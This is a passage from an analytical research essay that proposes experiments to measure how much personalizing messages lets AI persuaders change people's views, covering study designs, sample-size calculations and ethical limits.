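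These results fit the weak-model reading well, because people differed consistently in what persuaded them and ordinary profiles missed most of those differences. But the samples were small, and the outcome measured was a rating of a novel. Someone who distrusts bestsellers may still respond to arguments about immigration as everyone else does.

The UK conversations may already contain the data for a rough version of this test. Hackenburg and colleagues recorded more than 91,000 persuasive conversations and randomly assigned one of eight strategies to each, and some people had more than one conversation. If people differ consistently in which strategy persuades them, a person's two changes of view should be more alike when both conversations used the same strategy. But only about one pair in eight would have used the same strategy, so the comparison could detect only an s much larger than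 1 point.

### Carryover and the choice of issues

Repeated trials work only if one treatment has stopped acting before the next begins. An effect that lasts into the next period is called carryover. Araujo, Julious and Senn (2016), in *Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials*, write that these trials generally require a long-term condition and treatments with reversible effects. Doctors can usually wait for a drug to leave the body, but *Response heterogeneity* warns that the effects of psychological therapies may not wear off between periods.

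One persuasive message can affect how a person responds to the next. Someone who has learned that a congestion charge cut traffic in another city can't unlearn it before reading another message about congestion charges. *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (2026) tests for this carryover in a fact-checking experiment with 348 people, and the result was more than twice the usual threshold for significance.

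Using a new issue for each message avoids the most direct carryover. Participants could still grow tired, become suspicious or get used to a type of message, but randomizing the order of the types would keep these effects from favoring any one type.

The design's main weakness is that it can detect only preferences that hold across issues. If someone responds to stories on immigration but to statistics on taxes, the analysis would count the difference as noise. A result near zero would therefore mean that people have no general preference for one type of message. They could still differ in which argument about a particular issue moves them, like the two opponents of the congestion charge who responded in opposite ways to the same fact. The experiment would therefore give only a lower bound on s.

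### More data and stronger persuaders

Another experiment could give persuaders increasing amounts of data and test whether the gain from personalization rises. Every participant would provide basic demographics, a long survey, a two-hour interview and several months of chatbot history. For each message, the researcher would randomly assign how much of this data the persuader could use, from none to all of it. Because every participant would have provided the same kinds of data, being interviewed could not explain any difference between the conditions.

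The researcher would repeat the comparison with several persuaders, such as an old language model, a recent one and the best available. The pattern of gains across them would be more informative than the size of any single gain.

| Gain as the amount of data increases | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|
| Stays near zero for every persuader | Ceiling |
| Rises, and more steeply for stronger persuaders | Weak models |
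| Rises equally for every persuader | Thin profiles, not lack of skill, had limited the gain |
| Rises, then levels off at the same point for every persuader | The extra data add nothing useful, or the gain is close to its maximum |

A gain that stayed near zero could also mean that even the strongest persuader can't use the data well. A model may do worse with more information if it hasn't been trained to find what matters, as Park and colleagues found with people's Reddit histories. The test should therefore include a persuader trained to use long histories.

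Stronger persuaders may also fit every good argument into a generic message, which would leave a user model with nothing to add. Limiting every message to one or two sentences would force the persuader to choose which arguments to include.

*Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), varied the information a language model had about its users. For five days, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day getting relationship advice from the model. For one group, the model had no personal information. For another, it had a summary of a survey that typically took 26 minutes, and for a third, it had summaries of the person's earlier conversations. People noticed the personalization, but it had no detectable effect on how close they felt to the model or how many of its impossible suggestions they accepted in a final task. The group whose earlier conversations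 were summarized accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions, by 0.17 standard deviations, but this result was exploratory.

After the first session of the DeepMind trial, people in both personalized groups were less inclined to follow the advice than those in the control group, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. One of these groups used a model with a memory, but the memory was still empty, so the model differed from the control only in its instructions. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the instructions may explain the result. An experiment that varies the amount of data should therefore give the persuader the same instructions every time, even when it has no data. The trial also had too few people to detect small effects. Akbulut and colleagues planned it to detect differences of 0.30 standard deviations, ten times the gain from personal data in the UK conversations.

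In the experiment described in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), participants read arguments from models at different stages of training, and every argument draws on the reader's profile. The paper justifies personalizing every argument by citing an 81.2% increase in the odds of persuasion over a persuader without personal data. But that figure comes from the debates with GPT-4 and compares it with human opponents. If each model also wrote generic messages, the experiment could show whether the gain from personalization grows with training.

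### Swapped profiles

Most comparisons between personalized and generic messages change the persuader's instructions as well as the personal data, which may make the writing better or worse. A researcher can avoid this by having the persuader write every message from a real participant's profile, then showing each message to both that participant and a stranger. Both groups read the same messages, so any difference in persuasion must come from how well the messages suit their readers.

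An experiment could show each message written from a person's profile to that person and to a stranger. If strangers respond just as strongly as the intended readers, the profiles have not helped. A stronger response from the intended readers would mean that people differ in what persuades them and that the persuader has some idea of how. A third group should read the best generic message, because a message can suit its reader and still be less persuasive than a better-written one.

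The choice of stranger affects what the comparison measures. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, an older, right-leaning, religious man would see some posts written for a young, left-leaning woman who was not religious, so the comparison probably includes the harm done by a very bad match. A random stranger would be fairer, and a similar one would be more informative. If a message works equally well on its intended reader and on a stranger of the same age, gender and party, the persuader needed only those three facts. If it works better on its intended reader, the more detailed information is helping, and a company with years of somebody's messages might gain more.

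Conversations are harder to compare. An AI with the wrong profile might mention children the person doesn't have, and the mistake could put them off. Researchers could tell the AI never to mention personal facts, though it might still abandon a profile that clearly didn't fit. They would also need to keep conversation length and the number of factual claims the same in both groups. In the UK conversations, one or two extra claims were associated with about as much additional persuasion as personal data was, so even a small imbalance could hide a real gain from the correct profile or create a false one.

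Fixing the length of conversations would remove one possible benefit of personalization, because people may talk for longer to an AI with an accurate model of them. Researchers could run one version with fixed lengths to measure how well the arguments fit the person, and another without a length limit to measure the total effect.

The bigger weakness is that a null result would be ambiguous. A person's own profile and a swapped one would work equally well if people responded alike, but also if the persuader couldn't tell from a profile which argument to use. Adding repeated trials to this design would help separate these explanations. If there were large differences in how people responded across those trials and the correct profile still gave no advantage, the problem would be the user model.

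### Learning about one person over weeks

The most demanding design would let a system learn from its own attempts to persuade someone. Each day for several months, the system would send a message encouraging the person to do something, such as walk more or give to charity. It would record what the person did and use the results to choose later messages. Researchers would divide participants at random among three versions of the system:

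- one that learns from each person's own responses;
- one that learns only from other people's responses;
- one that chooses messages at random.

The difference between the first two versions is the gain from personalization, and the difference between the last two is the gain from finding better generic messages.

Health researchers have come close to this design. *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning* describes DIAMANTE, a 24-week trial that used text messages to encourage physical activity and counted steps with participants' phones. According to *The Impact of an Adaptive mHealth Intervention*, one group got daily messages personalized by an algorithm, a second got random messages, and a control group got only weekly requests to report their mood. No group had an algorithm that learned only from other people, so the personalized messages could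 beat the random ones just because the algorithm discovered which messages worked best on everybody.

*The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence*, which describes a similar trial, says that a major obstacle is predicting what patients will respond to. *The Potential Impact of Intelligent Systems for Mobile Health Self-Management Support* had reported more optimistic results from an earlier simulation, in which a learning algorithm raised the rate at which simulated patients took their medicine by 5 to 14 percentage points compared with existing approaches. But the simulation assumed that a message helped only if it addressed the patient's own reason for missing doses, such as forgetting or worrying about side effects. It therefore assumed large differences between people and tested only how well an algorithm could exploit them.

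On the weak-model reading, the version that learns from each person should gradually pull ahead of the one that learns from others. Suppose the system sends one message a day for 24 weeks, split equally among ten types, and responses are as noisy as in the UK conversations. If people's responses to each type stay the same, the personal version should lead by about 2.8 points at the end if s is 3 points, but by only 0.4 if s is 1. On the ceiling reading, the two versions should improve together.

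Researchers could run the same test in conversation with a chatbot. Half the participants would talk to a chatbot that has notes on its earlier attempts to persuade them. The other half would talk to one that has equally long and detailed notes on its attempts to persuade someone else. Both chatbots would have the same instructions, so the instructions alone could not explain an advantage for the correct notes. Donations and recorded habits would be better outcomes to measure than survey answers, because persuasion that changes attitudes often does not change behavior.

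A system like this may also learn things that have nothing to do with arguments, such as what time of day someone reads their messages. That could be very useful to a persuader, but it would not show that different arguments work on different people. Researchers could control for this by sending each message at a random time.

Keeping participants is another problem. In Carrillo and colleagues' study of weekly conversations, fewer than a third of those who registered finished all four weeks. In Akbulut and colleagues' study, 999 of the 1,107 people who completed the first session finished all five, but they were paid $20 an hour plus a $4 bonus. Paying people keeps them in the experiment, but it makes it hard to tell whether the system could hold their attention without payment.

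The main weakness is that people who sign up for help with walking already want to walk more. The system has to motivate them rather than change their minds, and it could succeed at one and fail at the other.

### Sample sizes and earlier null results

The number of people needed to detect a gain of δ points, with the usual 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of success, is

n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

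Here σ is the standard deviation of people's answers after adjusting for their starting views. The figure 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. If σ is 20 points, the formula gives these numbers:

| Gain to detect, in points | People in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.43 | 34,000 |
| 1 | 6,300 |
| 2 | 1,600 |
| 4 | 390 |

Halving the gain quadruples the number of people needed to detect it. An experiment with a few hundred people in each group will usually miss a gain of 2 points and has almost no chance of detecting the 0.43-point gain in the UK conversations. Yes-or-no outcomes are noisier. If about half of people sign a petition, σ is 50 points, and detecting a gain of 2 points takes about 9,800 people in each group.

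Most of the earlier null results are therefore evidence only against large gains. Judging by its published P value, the experiment with GPT-4's political messages could not reliably detect a gain smaller than about 3.2 points.

An experiment that can reliably detect a gain of 2 points still can't show how much better a future system might do, because a poor user model produces little gain even when s is large.

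Testing whether the gain grows with the persuader's strength takes even more people, because it compares two differences. With two persuaders, each tested with and without data, detecting a 2-point change in the gain takes about 3,100 people in each of the four groups, and detecting a 0.43-point change takes 68,000 in each.

Researchers can recruit fewer people by having each one read several messages. Suppose everyone reads ten messages written from their own profile and ten written from a stranger's, each on a different issue. About 3,400 people would then be enough to detect a gain of 0.43 points, instead of 68,000 split between two groups. The total number of messages read is the same, but recruiting 3,400 people is much easier. The calculation assumes that no message affects responses to later ones and that people pay equal attention to every message.

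### Ethical limits and prosocial topics

Researchers can't ethically test the most worrying kinds of persuasion, such as using someone's loneliness to sell them an investment or threatening to reveal what they told a chatbot in confidence. Covert persuasion is also hard to justify, as the reaction to the University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit showed. Even an open experiment that used months of chat history would need strict protection for very private data, and the people willing to share it may be unusually trusting.

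Prosocial topics partly avoid these limits. Researchers can try hard to persuade people to give to charity, take their medicine or give up a false belief without intending harm. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* cites an experiment by Costello and colleagues in which personalized conversations with a language model weakened conspiracy beliefs by about 20% among 2,190 believers, and the effect lasted two months. People can hold such beliefs firmly, so changing them may be a harder test than changing views on policies that participants have barely thought about.

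But a chatbot that argues against a conspiracy theory can rely on facts, while a manipulator may depend on lies, fear or shame. People may differ much more in what frightens or shames them than in which accurate argument convinces them. Experiments limited to harmless methods could then show a small s even if s were much larger for manipulative methods.

### What would count as a ceiling

These experiments can measure s only for messages that somebody has written. Likewise, the blood pressure trial's estimate of 4.4 mm Hg applies only to four existing kinds of drug. The trial ruled out large differences between two of them, lisinopril and candesartan, which act on the same hormone system. Testing only similar drugs would have made personalization look less valuable. Testing only messages that make the same argument would similarly suggest a limit that a more inventive persuader could exceed.

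Researchers could partly address this by repeating the trials with each new generation of models and with messages that differ as much as possible. The evidence for a ceiling would be strong if three things held across several generations. First, s would have to stay small as the messages became more varied and more persuasive on average. Second, the strongest persuaders would have to gain almost nothing from long personal histories, even after being trained to use them. Third, the results would have to be the same for behavior over months as for attitudes right after a message.

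A small s would settle the question only if it were very small. If s were 1 point, a perfect choice among ten equally good messages would gain 1.5 points, and a perfect choice among a thousand would gain 3.2. If s were 0.5, the choice among a thousand would still gain 1.6. With 40 messages per person, an experiment would need about 4,000 people to rule out an s above 1 point, even if the true value were zero, and about 63,000 to rule out an s above 0.5. These trials would still miss differences specific to one issue.

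Evidence against a ceiling would be easier to obtain. Suppose messages written from people's own profiles beat the best generic messages by several points, messages written from strangers' profiles did not, and other researchers replicated the result. The ceiling reading would then be wrong for those people and messages, even if earlier experiments found no benefit from personalization.

Even many small estimates of s could not rule out a breakthrough by a much stronger system. Such a system might find kinds of argument that no person or model has tried, and we could infer little about those from the values of s measured so far. A steady trend over five generations of models would make a breakthrough less likely, but the sixth generation could still depart from the trend.

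Rare but very large effects would also be hard to exclude. Suppose one in ten thousand pairings of person and message moves the person by an extra 50 points. If 4,000 people each read 40 messages, about 16 of the 160,000 pairings would have this effect. But random variation of 16 points would produce an equally large change in about 140 others. Researchers couldn't tell the two groups apart by showing people the same message again, because those it had really persuaded would already have changed their minds.
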